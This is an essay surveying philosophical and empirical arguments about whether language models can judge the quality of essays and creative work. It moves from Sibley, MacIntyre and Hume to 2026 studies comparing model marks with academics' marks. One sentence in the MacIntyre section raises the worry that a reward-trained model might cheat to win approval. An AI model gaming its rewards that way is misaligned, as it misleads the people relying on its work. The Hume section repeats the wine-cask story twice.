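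Sibley then imagined a man who has no taste and wants to hide it. The man works out some rules by careful observation, and by applying them he often says the right thing about a vase or a poem. In Sibley's view, he has only guessed that the vase is delicate and has not begun to grasp what delicacy is. A slight change in the object could make his rules fail without warning. Someone could also falsely tell him that a vase was delicate and invent an explanation, and he could not detect the lie. Sibley thought a word like "intelligent" was different, because a man whose rules for it often worked would have begun to understand it.

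The argument is a strong objection to a rubric that tries to define "vivid" by a list, such as strong verbs and at least two sensory details, because a student can supply both and still write something lifeless. It is an equally strong objection to Page's Project Essay Grade, which uses multiple regression. The regression gives a feature the same weight wherever it occurs, so an uncommon word adds the same amount to the score whether it improves the sentence or ruins it.

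Sibley's argument is much weaker against judgment learned from examples. He thought that people learn aesthetic words from samples rather than rules, and that a work's aesthetic qualities depend on its ordinary features, so a learner could pick up the connection even if nobody can state it. A language model can respond to combinations of words, and it need not give regular metre the same weight in every poem. Sibley would still have objected, because he wrote that no principles we derive from examples, "however complex", will guide us reliably to new cases, and a model's learned weights might be such a principle. But his examples show only that single features don't determine a verdict, not that a sufficiently flexible learner must fail. His imaginary man suggests a way to find out, which is to test whether the judge notices a small change that ruins a good passage, or accepts a confident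 but false explanation.

Chenyu Yang of Southern Methodist University has revived the argument and applied it to language models. Yang distinguishes craft, which can be assessed by a field's standards, from taste, which means judging the work from outside the field. Taste depends on features of the context that no fixed list can name in advance, and Yang connects this with the frame problem, an old difficulty in AI about how a program can tell which facts are relevant to a situation. Yang also argues that text loses much of the experience people draw on when they judge, because it records only a small part of what they see and feel. The point about lists has the same weakness as before when applied to a learned judge, which has no fixed list. The point about text is stronger for some kinds of work than others, since a student's derivation loses nothing as text, while a judge of a eulogy may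 need to know a good deal about the family. Yang concedes that most professional judgment consists of applying codified frameworks, and that language models do this effectively.

Few school rubrics consist mainly of words like "delicate". Some essay rubrics reserve "thoughtful" for the top mark, but that word is close to "intelligent", and a marker can usually point to the features that establish that an essay is thoughtful. For such criteria, Sibley's own view implies that a judge whose rules often give the right answer has at least begun to understand.

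### Taking part in the practice

Alasdair MacIntyre's argument covers any sufficiently rich human activity, so it is broader than the view that models can judge arguments but not art. *The Nature of the Virtues* (MacIntyre, 1981) defines a practice as a complex, cooperative and socially established activity with its own standards of excellence. People who try to meet those standards achieve goods internal to the activity, and over time they extend both their abilities and their idea of what the activity is for. Chess, farming, painting, music, physics, biology and the work of the historian are all practices under this definition, but tic-tac-toe and planting turnips are not.

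MacIntyre's best-known example is a clever seven-year-old who doesn't want to learn chess but badly wants candy. The child agrees to play for candy and, as long as candy is the only reason to play, has every reason to cheat if cheating will work. MacIntyre hopes the child will eventually find other reasons in the game itself, such as a particular kind of analytical skill or strategic imagination. These are internal goods, available only through chess or a game very like it, whereas candy is an external good, like money or fame, which one could get in other ways. In *After Virtue*, the book the essay comes from, he adds that people can recognise internal goods only by taking part, and that those who lack the experience are "incompetent thereby as judges of internal goods".

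The argument against model judges would run:

1. Only someone who has taken part in a practice can judge the goods internal to it.
2. Merit in an essay, a painting or a scientific paper is a good internal to a practice.
3. A language model has not taken part in any practice.
4. It therefore cannot judge that merit.

The third premise is weaker than it looks, because models write essays and proofs as well as mark them. MacIntyre could reply that producing essays is not enough to count as taking part. A participant accepts the standards and tries to meet them, whereas a model that learned to write from rewards resembles the child who plays chess for candy. That is a fair worry about what such a model will do when it can win approval by cheating. But a child who plays only for candy will still learn to recognise a strong move if winning honestly is the only way to get the candy.

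The first premise also covers two different kinds of good. *Missing the point?* (2026) notes that, in MacIntyre's example of portrait painting, the internal goods include both excellent portraits and the good of living a painter's life. It is plausible that only painters know what that life is worth, but much less plausible that only they can recognise an excellent portrait. Hullman, Holtzman and Gelman (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Aesthetic Judgment*, observe that people don't generally expect critics to create great works themselves, and the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans argue that long conversation with practitioners can give people expert judgment without practice. Because a marker judges the portrait, the argument depends on the more doubtful claim that only painters can recognise an excellent one.

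Unlike the acquaintance principle, MacIntyre's argument extends to work whose purpose one can state without mentioning anyone's experience. *MacIntyre on Rational Judgment* (2006), a post on a blog about mathematics and philosophy, discusses whether mathematicians share the kind of common good MacIntyre describes. If they do, an outsider may be unable to say whether a proof is illuminating or a problem was worth a decade of work, but can still check that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones. The argument also doesn't apply to many classroom exercises, which are closer to planting turnips than to farming, MacIntyre's example of a practice.

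### Caring about the verdict

The philosopher John Haugeland wrote in *Understanding Natural Language* (1979) that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". Ordinary stories depend on things like shame and loyalty. Haugeland argued that a reader with nothing of that kind to lose could not properly follow such stories, and that only a being that cares about who it is can read.

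In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Brian Cantwell Smith distinguishes "reckoning" from "judgment". Reckoning is what computers do: they calculate and process representations, which Smith allows can be extremely powerful. Judgment is deliberation that rests on ethical commitment and fits the situation at hand. Someone who judges in this sense knows that the world may not match her descriptions of it, and she holds herself responsible for any mismatch. Extending this argument to essay marking suggests that a language model can produce marks but cannot judge the essays, because judging requires a commitment to getting it right and the model, which cares about nothing, has no such commitment.

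*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a similar contrast based on consequences. People can lose relationships or their livelihood by judging badly, so they feel accountable. According to the paper, a language model's judgment is only a probability distribution over the next piece of text, and the model can defend it only "by generating further statistically plausible text". This last point is weaker than it sounds, because an examiner defending a mark also produces more words, and what matters is whether those words answer the objection.

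Having something at stake can also make judgment worse. An examiner may mark generously because her department needs its students to pass, or harshly because a script attacks her own research. Universities hide candidates' names partly to stop markers from acting on what they care about. This counts against arguments that treat exposure to consequences as the source of good judgment. It doesn't count against Smith's argument, which concerns a commitment to the truth about the work rather than an interest in the outcome.

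A commitment to getting things right should affect how a marker works. She rereads a script that puzzles her, questions the mark scheme when a good answer doesn't fit it, and, when she can't tell whether a claim is true, looks it up or admits that she doesn't know. A model could do all this without caring, and Smith would still call it reckoning rather than judgment. The student would get careful marking either way, but would have no one to hold responsible if the model's mark turned out to be unjust. That is more a reason for a person to take responsibility for the mark than a reason to doubt its accuracy.

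Smith's argument applies to every kind of work, but it is weakest for the birthday calculation, because a calculator can get the answer right without caring about anything. Caring is more likely to affect the judgment when the instructions don't cover the case, such as when a student has shown that the question itself rests on a mistake.

### Defining quality by what machines lack

Hullman and colleagues wrote about how people judge AI output, not how AI judges work. They argue that people bring habits formed by museums and art criticism. Museum visitors treat a painting as evidence of the circumstances that produced it, and also look in it for some timeless human essence. People now read a chatbot's answers in both ways. One of their examples is Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach* and examined ChatGPT's attempt to explain, in his voice, why he wrote it. He found the text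 vapid. It got his reasons wrong, which anyone could check against his own account, but his objection to its artificiality is much harder to assess.

Hullman and colleagues criticise the habit of defining art by what other things lack. They quote the philosopher Giorgio Agamben, who compared a failed artwork to a corpse, which has everything a living body has except what makes it alive. They argue that if critics assume from the start that AI output lacks the essential thing, analysing that output becomes self-defeating. The same problem arises when someone says that a model's marks lack real judgment but cannot name a case in which real judgment would have given a different mark. Sibley avoids this problem because he said how his tasteless man would go wrong. The claim that computers don't give a damn is more open to the objection, at least until someone explains what difference caring would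 make.

When a person answers well on the questions we can check, we tend to trust them on those we can't, because we know roughly how human abilities are related. Hullman and colleagues see no reason to extend this trust to a neural network unless someone has shown that it generalises as people do, and they note that in 2023, small changes to a model's instructions could disrupt its performance. A model's accuracy on proofs is therefore weak evidence about its judgment of poems. *The Algorithmic Eye* proposes language models as the "true critics" of David Hume's theory of taste because they have read so much. Wide reading helps qualify a critic, but it doesn't show that the critic can tell good work from bad.

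### Knowing the aim without sharing it

An atheist who has studied sermons can often tell which ones would strengthen a congregation's faith, and a chess coach who is sick of the game can still spot a lazy move. They understand what the activity is for without wanting what it offers. If a model could do the same, it might understand the purpose of a marking standard without having a stake in whether anyone meets it.

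In his own essay, for example, MacIntyre explains why Homer counted physical strength among the excellences of a man, which most people today would not. Homer's leading figure was the warrior king, and the excellences were the qualities such a man needed in battle and in the games. MacIntyre also explains Benjamin Franklin's list of virtues, which included cleanliness and silence, by Franklin's aim of success on earth and in heaven. MacIntyre had not lived as a Bronze Age king and didn't share Franklin's outlook, but he learned what each list was for by reading, and we can use what he learned to judge a quality that neither author mentions. He could object that he had at least lived a human life, with its own roles and ambitions, and could compare Homer's world with that. A language model has only what people have written about such lives, and nobody has shown how much of the understanding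 depends on having lived one.

The argument that a model can judge quality without experience or a stake in the work is strongest where people can say what the work should achieve. A model can learn from text that a methods section should let another laboratory repeat the experiment, and it doesn't need to want the experiment repeated to notice that the temperature is missing. The argument is weaker where the aim is an experience people struggle to describe. *Aesthetic Testimony and Aesthetic Concepts* (2024) argues that understanding why something has aesthetic value depends on using aesthetic concepts, and that some of these are too fine-grained for people to acquire from certain kinds of testimony. Even *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment* suggests that capturing preferences people cannot put into words may take information from the body and senses. A model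 that learned the word "haunting" from reviews could apply it well to stories like those reviewed, but still miss a story that haunts people in a way no reviewer has described.

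## What makes someone an expert judge of other people's work

Some people judge stories, essays and scientific papers much better than others do, but the better judges are hard to identify because no instrument measures the quality of an essay the way a stopwatch measures a runner's time. People usually test a judge by checking for agreement with other judges, and trials of LLM judges mostly do the same. But a whole profession can share a mistake, so philosophers and social scientists have looked for signs of expertise that don't depend on agreement.

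### Hume and the key in the wine cask

David Hume's *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) retells a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a cask. One says it is good apart from a slight taste of leather. The other also likes it, but tastes iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key at the bottom, tied to a leather thong.

In a story Hume retells from Don Quixote, two kinsmen taste wine from a cask. One notices only a hint of leather and the other only a hint of iron, and the bystanders laugh at both. When the cask is emptied, there is a key on a leather thong at the bottom, which shows that both men were right. Hume adds that their taste would have been just as good if nobody had emptied the cask, though it would have been harder to convince the bystanders.

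Markers can sometimes confirm a judgment too. A teacher who thinks a quotation sounds wrong for its author can look it up and discover that the student misquoted it. But no such check can prove that an introduction is dull. For such cases, Hume suggests using general principles drawn from works that people have admired for centuries. We show a bad critic a principle, give examples in which he feels its effect himself, and then show that it applies to the work in front of him. Sibley would have expected this method to fail with a word like "delicate".

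Hume lists five marks of a true judge and explains what goes wrong without each one. A critic without delicacy notices only the most obvious qualities of a work, and one without practice is confused and hesitant. A critic who has compared few works admires trivial merits. Prejudice distorts a critic's responses, and a critic without good sense misses the merits of design and reasoning. Hume writes that strong flavours don't test a palate, so delicacy should be tested with a mixture of small ingredients. For someone marking essays, the equivalent test would be a small but serious fault in an otherwise good essay.

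Good sense includes judging a work by what it is for. Hume writes that every work of art has "a certain end or purpose", such as persuading in oratory and instructing in history. A critic who reads a speech written for a distant audience therefore has to imagine being in that audience. This idea is close to the purpose hypothesis about LLM judges.

Hume's standard of taste is the joint verdict of true judges, so agreement matters, but only among people who have qualified on other grounds. He admits that the question of how to tell them from pretenders is embarrassing. He answers that whether someone has good sense or is free from prejudice is a question of fact, which people can argue about as they do other facts. He also accepts that there are some disagreements in which nobody is at fault and which no standard can settle. For example, a reader may prefer Ovid at twenty and Horace at forty.

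### Passing as a specialist

The sociologists Collins and Evans reject MacIntyre's view that only participants can judge a practice, at least for technical judgments. *Expertise Revisited I* (2015) distinguishes two kinds of expertise. Contributory expertise is the ability to do a specialist's work. Interactional expertise is fluency in the specialists' language, which a person can acquire by spending a long time talking with them. Collins and Evans argue that someone with only interactional expertise, who cannot do the work, can still understand it well enough to make technical judgments as good as a practitioner's.

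The idea came partly from Collins's own experience. He was not a physicist, but in the mid-1990s he began a long study of physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves. By 2000 he was having a heated argument with Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO detector project, about whether the team had learned enough about noise from a 40-metre prototype to build detectors four kilometres long.

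Collins and Evans test interactional expertise with an imitation game. In their description, quoted in Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008), a judge asks open-ended questions of a full expert and of someone with only interactional expertise, and tries to tell which is which. In one version, the judges could not tell colour-blind people from people with normal sight by talking to them about colour. Colour-blind people have spent their lives among others who talk about colour, so they know how to talk about it. According to *Experiments with interactional expertise*, the judges could pick out people who had not been immersed in a group's language. Collins has twice passed as a gravitational-wave physicist.

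Collins and Evans propose that no test involving language alone can distinguish the best interactional experts from practitioners. They did not really believe this when they began testing blind people in 2007, and were surprised when they did not find the point at which it failed. If they are right, a referee could judge experiments well without ever having run one.

The game tests whether someone can talk like a specialist, but a person could do that and still judge work badly. It also needs an expert as its judge, so it can identify experts only when one is already known. A reviewer in American Scientist objected that Collins and Evans confuse expertise with ordinary abilities, because their experiments treat seeing colours as a form of expertise.

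Collins thinks a language model cannot have interactional expertise, because that comes from living among experts, which a computer cannot do. In *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026), Collins, Grote and colleagues give the example of physicists, who learn from one another, mostly face to face, which fringe papers to ignore. They also asked several models to write up a fictional discovery in which LIGO had detected a neutron star of 10 solar masses spiralling into a black hole of 1,000 solar masses. Neutron stars cannot be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses, but only one or two of the models pointed this out. None mentioned that LIGO could not have detected so heavy a system, because the frequency of its waves would be too low. A good referee should catch such mistakes. But the models were told to write the paper, not to referee it, so some may have recognised a problem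 and followed the instructions anyway.

### Why markers cannot list all their criteria

Many universities require markers to use a rubric, hoping to make grades less arbitrary. In the most common scheme, the marker scores the work on each criterion, multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, argues that for essays, designs and other open-ended work, this method often produces a different grade from the one an expert would give by judging the work as a whole, and that the expert's grade is usually more accurate.

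According to Sadler, experienced academics sometimes find an essay brilliant even though it isn't outstanding on every criterion, so its scores cannot add up to the top grade. Another essay may do well on every criterion and still seem mediocre. Many markers respond by adjusting the criterion scores until the total matches the grade they think the work deserves. Sadler also notes that markers may agree on a grade while disagreeing substantially about the separate criteria, in which case the shared grade conceals that they saw different merits in the work.

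Some criteria emerge only during marking. A student might realise halfway through a laboratory report that the apparatus was faulty, and prove it. The rubric may not have a line for this, even though it is the best thing in the report. The marker can see that it matters, but the department has promised students that only the published criteria count. A longer rubric would help only a little. Sadler once collected more than 50 criteria for written work from published lists, most of which had 6 to 12 criteria each, and even that collection was incomplete.

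He proposes a demanding test for any list of criteria. The list is sufficient only if nobody can find or invent an outstanding work that doesn't excel on every criterion, or a work that is strong on every criterion but isn't good. A criterion that only counts citations fails both parts, as the two paragraphs about shared birthdays show.

Sadler based these observations on conversations with academics, not on an experiment. For *Mark my words*, Bloxham, Boyd and Orr (2011) asked 12 lecturers at two English universities to think aloud while marking two assignments each. The lecturers almost always reached an overall verdict, and none built up the grade by adding marks for separate criteria. Four had no written criteria to hand, and another two had them but didn't use them to decide the grade. The rest mostly consulted them afterwards, to refine or justify the mark. One lecturer decided that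 an essay was a high C and gave it 58, "which means that all the assessed learning outcomes are satisfactory". Hills expects a person who understands to draw the conclusion from the reasons, but this lecturer chose the grade first and worked out the reasons from it.

The grade may still be right, since a chess player can see that a move is good before being able to explain it. But a student who reads the completed rubric will get a misleading idea of how the marker reached the grade. Sadler trusts the overall impression more than the sum, but an impression can come from something irrelevant, such as the student's spelling.

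### The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index

*Empirical assessment of expertise*, a 2003 paper by the psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau, proposes a way to measure expertise when nobody knows the right answers. An expert should respond differently to different things and similarly to the same thing on different occasions. The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) index is the ratio of the two:

CWS = discrimination / inconsistency.

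With numerical marks, discrimination is how far apart a judge's average marks for different essays are, measured by the mean square between items. Inconsistency is how much the judge's marks for the same essay vary, measured by the mean square within items.

In an invented example, three judges mark four essays out of 10, then mark them again a month later, when they have forgotten the first marks. The essays get shorter and better from A to D. The third judge looks only at length.

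| Essay | Careful marker | Erratic marker | Judge of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, long and padded | 2, 3 | 3, 5 | 8, 8 |
| B | 4, 4 | 6, 4 | 5, 6 |
| C | 5, 6 | 4, 6 | 4, 4 |
| D, short and excellent | 8, 8 | 7, 5 | 2, 3 |
| **CWS** | **44** | **0.67** | **44** |

The careful marker's averages for the four essays are 2.5, 4, 5.5 and 8, and the average of those is 5. To find the mean square between essays, square each essay's distance from 5, add up the squares, multiply by the two marks per essay, and divide by one less than the number of essays:

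2 × (2.5² + 1² + 0.5² + 3²) / 3 = 11.

For the mean square within essays, square the difference between each pair of marks, halve it, and average the results over the four essays:

(0.5 + 0 + 0.5 + 0) / 4 = 0.25.

The index is 11 / 0.25 = 44. The erratic marker's figures are 1.33 and 2, which give 0.67.

The judge who marks by length also scores 44, despite putting the essays in exactly the wrong order. The formula uses only the spread of the marks, so it makes no difference which essay got which mark. A program that counted words would score even higher, because it would give each essay the same mark both times, making its inconsistency zero and its index infinite.

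Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009) explain in *Criteria for performance evaluation* that a high score on the CWS index is necessary for expertise but not sufficient. They tested the index on tasks that have right answers. Twenty students did sums in their heads under time pressure, and their ranking by CWS correlated at 0.46 with their ranking by accuracy. For 12 golfers putting at a target, the correlation was 0.68. Closeness to the group's average answer tracked accuracy well in both experiments, but Weiss and colleagues warn that people can also agree on poor answers. The index also doesn't always distinguish experienced people from novices. In the first study of *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins had qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students rate the risk of flying in various weather conditions, and found no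 significant difference between the groups' scores.

The index becomes more useful if the experimenter chooses carefully what counts as the same item. Suppose each essay is padded with 200 extra words before it is marked a second time. A good marker should treat it as the same essay, or a slightly worse one. The judge who marks by length might give 8, 5, 4 and 2 to the originals and 10, 7, 6 and 4 to the padded copies. These higher scores now count as inconsistency, and the index falls from 44 to about 6. But someone has to decide that padding is irrelevant before designing such a test, because that can't be derived from the formula.

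### How well human markers do

People who grade the same work often disagree. In a 1961 study, Paul Diederich and colleagues at ETS asked 53 readers from several professions to sort 300 student essays into nine grades, without giving them any criteria. About 94% of the essays received at least seven of the nine grades, and none received fewer than five. The readers fell into groups with different priorities. Some cared most about ideas, for example, and others about mechanics such as spelling.

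That design invited disagreement, because the readers were free to decide what good writing was. But judges still disagree when they have experience and shared criteria. Bloxham, den Outer and colleagues studied 24 experienced UK assessors in four subjects and found that they varied in which criteria they used, how they ranked them and how they scored work on them (*Let's stop the pretence of consistent marking*). SEDA's *Most assessment involves unreliable professional judgement* (2024) describes final-year project reports on which markers mostly differed by one or two degree classes. Some of this disagreement may be the kind Hume considered blameless, but it can still decide whether a student gets a first or a lower second.

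Markers also let one quality of a text affect their judgment of another, which psychologists call a halo effect. Trüb, Lohmann and colleagues, in *Pursuing fair writing assessment* (2026), asked 200 trainee primary teachers to each mark four stories on nine criteria. Sixth-grade pupils had written the stories in English as a foreign language. The researchers then used two experts' ratings on all nine criteria to predict the trainees' marks on each one. The experts' ratings of spelling and vocabulary best predicted the trainees' marks for grammatical correctness, with standardised coefficients of 0.27 and 0.24. The coefficient for the experts' ratings of grammatical correctness was 0.10, too small to distinguish from zero. If the trainees had judged grammatical correctness on its own, only those ratings should have helped to predict their marks for it.

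Yet the trainees' marks for grammatical correctness correlated at 0.50 with the experts' ratings. From that figure alone, the trainees would appear to judge grammar moderately well, but they seem mostly to have been judging things that go with good grammar, much as Page's program did. Most of them had never marked English texts before, so experienced teachers may do better. But Trüb and colleagues also describe an experiment by Rezaei and Lovorn (2010) in which the markers used a rubric and still showed a strong halo effect. A text with good grammar and spelling got high marks for content although it didn't cover what was required, and a badly spelled text that did cover it got low marks.

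The effect of length on scores is harder to interpret. *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) analysed 2,389 essays that students in Germany and Switzerland had written in English in 30 minutes. Professional raters had scored the essays. The students' proficiency in English and background factors such as gender and general cognitive ability explained 38% of the variation in the scores. Adding the number of words raised this to 62%. The raters may have been biased towards longer essays, but a student needs some space to develop an argument, and writing a lot in half an hour in a foreign language is an achievement. Fleckenstein and colleagues point out that length may be a merit in a timed essay and a fault in an email.

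Fleckenstein and colleagues then gave 84 trainee teachers essays chosen so that long and short ones had the same professional scores. The trainees scored the short ones higher, especially among weak essays, where short texts averaged 2.33 on a scale from 0 to 5 and long texts 1.49. The trainees may have been biased against length, or the professionals may have been too generous to long essays, in which case the long essays were worse than short ones with the same score. Fleckenstein and colleagues think it implausible that novices were less biased than trained raters. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right, because it has nothing like Hume's key to check the trainees' scores against, only the scores of other markers.

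Kunievsky and Pertusi (2026), in *Content vs. Form*, tried to separate what students say from how they say it. They used persuasive essays by American school students, which people had scored from 1 to 6. Richer students scored 0.67 points higher on average than poorer students. The researchers had a language model rewrite each essay several times, changing the style but keeping the argument. They attributed 69% of the gap to content, 26% to style and 5% to differences in how people scored the two groups' essays.

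These figures are shares of the gap between two groups of students, not of the marks, so they don't prove that human markers care mostly about content. If both groups wrote in much the same style, style could have a large effect on everyone's marks and still explain little of the gap. Kunievsky and Pertusi also predicted the marks for the rewritten essays, using statistical models trained on the human marks, rather than having people mark them. They assumed that style adds the same amount to the score whatever the content. That may be wrong, because one experiment that Trüb and colleagues review found that the quality of a text's organisation affected its marks on other criteria more when the text was weak overall.

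### What to ask of any judge

These studies suggest six requirements for a judge, human or machine. They overlap with Hills's list of abilities, but also include being consistent and knowing when to depart from the rubric.

| Does the judge... | How to find out | How human experts do |
|---|---|---|
| discriminate between better and worse work? | Include work that differs in small but important ways | Fairly well when the differences are large |
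| mark the same work consistently? | Return it later, in a different order | Uncertain for one marker over time, and often badly between markers |
| ignore what is irrelevant? | Change only the spelling, or add padding | Often badly, even with a rubric |
| give its real reasons? | Change the feature it cites and see whether the mark moves | Often badly, since many decide first and consult the criteria afterwards |
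| handle new cases? | Use good and bad work of a kind it has not met | Largely untested in these studies |
| notice when a criterion no longer serves its purpose? | Include work that meets the criterion and defeats its purpose, and the reverse | Sometimes well, though the rules may forbid them to act on it |

Bloxham, Boyd and Orr recorded small examples of the last ability. One lecturer mentally gave a student credit for discussing something that wasn't in the criteria. Another objected that the published description of an upper second required only "straightforward broad evaluation and reflection", when students at that level should be able to do considerably more. Both lecturers were comparing the rubric with their idea of what the course was meant to teach. The study's twelve volunteers are too few to show how common this is.

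Agreement with other markers is not on the list because its value depends on how the markers reached their verdicts. Agreement is good evidence that a step in a derivation is faulty when two markers notice the problem independently, but it is weak evidence of an argument's quality when both are impressed by neat spelling.

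## Comparisons of models' marks with human marks

In 2026, several teams had language models mark student writing that people had already marked. Some found very little agreement between the models' marks and the human marks, while others found almost as much as between two human markers.

### Quadratic weighted kappa

Counting identical marks is a crude way to measure agreement. It treats a near miss like a gross error, and a judge can do well by giving everyone the most common mark. Researchers therefore often use quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which corrects for chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones:

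QWK = 1 − Σ (i − j)² O<sub>ij</sub> / Σ (i − j)² E<sub>ij</sub>.

Here O<sub>ij</sub> is the share of essays that the first marker gave i and the second gave j. E<sub>ij</sub> is the share that would get those two marks if someone shuffled the second marker's marks among the essays at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

In this invented case, a person and three models mark four essays.

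| Marker | Marks for A, B, C, D | Mean squared difference from the person | Same, after random shuffling | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1, 2, 3, 4 | | | |
| Cautious model | 2, 2, 3, 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Generous model | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.71 |
| Model that always gives 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

The cautious model is off by one mark on two of the four essays, so its mean squared difference is 0.5 and its QWK is 1 − 0.5/1.5 = 0.67. The generous model ranks the essays in the same order as the person but scores only 0.71. A low QWK can therefore mean that a model can't distinguish better essays from worse ones, or just that it uses the scale differently from the person.

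### Psychology essays at three universities

OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, published in May 2026, uses 761 psychology essays that a Cambridge-led team collected from 125 undergraduates at Cambridge, Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan universities. Academics had marked the essays out of 100 as part of the students' degrees. The team then had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark them again. They wrote 27 versions of the instructions, tried them all on a fifth of the essays and kept the best version for each model. They also combined the three models' marks into a weighted average.

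British universities group marks into classes, such as a First (70 and above) and an upper second (60 to 69). The combined mark fell in the same class as the human mark for 63% of the Cambridge essays, 53% of the Nottingham essays and 35% of the Manchester essays. The table gives fuller figures from the team's later paper, *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026), for the 608 essays they had not used to choose the instructions. "Typical error" is the square root of the average squared error, so large errors count for more.

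| University | Same class | Average difference in marks | QWK | Models' typical error | Typical error if every essay got the average mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 | 7.3 | 9.0 |
| Nottingham | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 35% | 8.3 | 0.34 | 10.5 | 11.2 |

As the last column shows, the models at Nottingham and Manchester did only slightly better than someone who gave every essay the average mark without reading it. About 36% of the Manchester essays had human marks in the 60s, so calling every essay an upper second would have matched the human class as often as the models did. At Cambridge, doing this would have matched the human class for 53% of essays, and the models did clearly better. The instructions also mattered. Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues report in *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific* that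 at each university, the worst pairing of model and instructions had a larger typical error than giving every essay the average mark.

It is hard to say how well the models should have done, because each essay had only one official mark and nobody knows how well two academics would have agreed on these essays. In earlier studies of psychology marking that Corsi and colleagues cite, the correlation between two human markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93. The combined marks had a rank correlation with the human marks of 0.68 at Cambridge, 0.48 at Nottingham and 0.39 at Manchester, so only Manchester fell below that range. The models may have judged the Manchester essays badly, or the human marks there may have been less consistent.

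On average, the models' marks were 3.1 points further from the human marks at Manchester than at Cambridge. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, which announced the results, suggested that this was because the marks at Manchester covered a wider range, but the later paper found that the different mix of grades accounted for only 0.4 of those points. The models were less accurate at Manchester even on essays of the same class. Corsi and colleagues conclude that whatever ability current models have to evaluate work does not carry over from one setting to another. Differences in how the two universities mark could also explain the gap.

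Giving the models the full rubric didn't make any of them more accurate, and it made Gemini's marks worse by 1.3 points on average. Claude and Gemini did best with instructions that contained no rubric. This is weak evidence that the models don't understand what a department's criteria are for. A judge that did understand might be expected to benefit from reading them, but most of the lecturers whom Bloxham, Boyd and Orr recorded didn't use the criteria to decide their grades either.

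### Too many middling marks

All three models gave too many marks near the middle. Where two essays' human marks differed by 10 points, the models' marks differed by only 2.5 to 3 on average. The combined models marked essays with human marks below 50 about 12 points too high, and Firsts about 12 points too low. The University of Cambridge quotes Alexandru Marcoci, one of the researchers, as saying that human markers are more willing to pick out exceptional or weak work.

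Some of this would happen with any second marker. An essay that gets 80 has usually had some luck in who marked it, so another academic would tend to give it less. If two people spread their marks equally widely and their marks correlate between 0.47 and 0.93, a 10-point difference in the first person's marks goes with an average difference of 4.7 to 9.3 points in the second's. The models' difference was only 2.5 to 3 points, so they bunched their marks together more than a second human marker would.

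To correct this, the researchers told the models how many essays usually fall into each class, which made Claude and Gemini about half a point more accurate. Adding a warning that language models bunch their marks helped none of the models. The researchers also rescaled the models' marks to have the same average and spread as the human marks. Compared with adding a fixed number of points to each mark, this raised Claude's QWK from 0.46 to 0.49 but also raised its average error from 6.7 to 7.6 points. The QWK rose even though rescaling leaves the essays in the same order and adds no information about any of them.

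Bunched marks are poor evidence about whether a model understands quality. A marker who is unsure which of two essays is better may sensibly give both 65, though this is unfair to a student who deserved 80.

### Length, vocabulary and sentence complexity

The May report described the models as oversensitive to language. Their marks rose with an essay's length, range of vocabulary and sentence complexity, whereas the human marks showed almost no relationship with these features. Corsi and colleagues got different results in the later paper, where they combined 33 features of each essay into six broader measures. A one-unit increase in the measure covering length and density of information went with 0.98 more marks from people and 0.84 more from the models. Richer vocabulary also went with higher marks from both. Only sentence complexity affected the models' marks without detectably affecting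 the human ones.

The models' marks were still easier to predict from the language. The six measures, together with the university, accounted for 32% to 37% of the variation in each model's marks but only 11% of the variation in the human marks. Human marks probably contain more random variation, which no measure of the text can predict. But even if half the variation in the human marks were random, the measures and the university would account for only 22% of the rest.

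This supports the surface hypothesis to some extent, but it doesn't show that sentence complexity caused the higher marks. Students who handle complicated ideas may also write more complicated sentences. Human markers also tend to reward irrelevant features. To find out whether sentence complexity affects marks, researchers have to change the complexity of the sentences while keeping the ideas the same.

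OpRaise states that academic judgement is based on reasoning while AI marks are "based on statistical predictions". The researchers didn't test this. They compared marks and counted features of the text, but didn't study how the academics reached their marks or what happened inside the models. Ofqual's *Principles of AI use in marking*, from England's exams regulator, similarly says language models lack "true semantic understanding". Both statements may be true, but measuring how closely AI marks agree with human marks can't establish them.

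The models agreed with one another much more than with the academics, with a QWK above 0.74 for every pair of models. All three erred in the same direction on 63% of essays, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent. They also gave nearly the same marks when asked again, unlike the five earlier models in *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (2025). Those models were inconsistent from one attempt to the next on 67 Italian psychology essays, and their agreement with the human marks was too low to distinguish from chance.

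Corsi and colleagues warn against treating agreement among three models from different companies as independent evidence, because the models may share a bias. The bunching shows that they share at least one. But the figure of 63% counts every departure from the human mark as the models' error. If an academic misjudged an essay and all three models judged it correctly, the models would also appear to err together.

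### Choosing between two stories

No More Marking, a British company, uses comparative judgement, in which a judge picks the better of two pieces of writing and a statistical model turns many such choices into a scale. Schools can use human judges, AI judges or a mixture. In *The black box of AI assessment* (April 2026), Christodoulou and Wheadon, the company's director of education and chief executive, report that two people choose the same piece of creative writing about 85% of the time, and that their AI judges agree with people on 82% to 83% of pairs. The company sells this service, and the article ends by offering readers free credits to try it.

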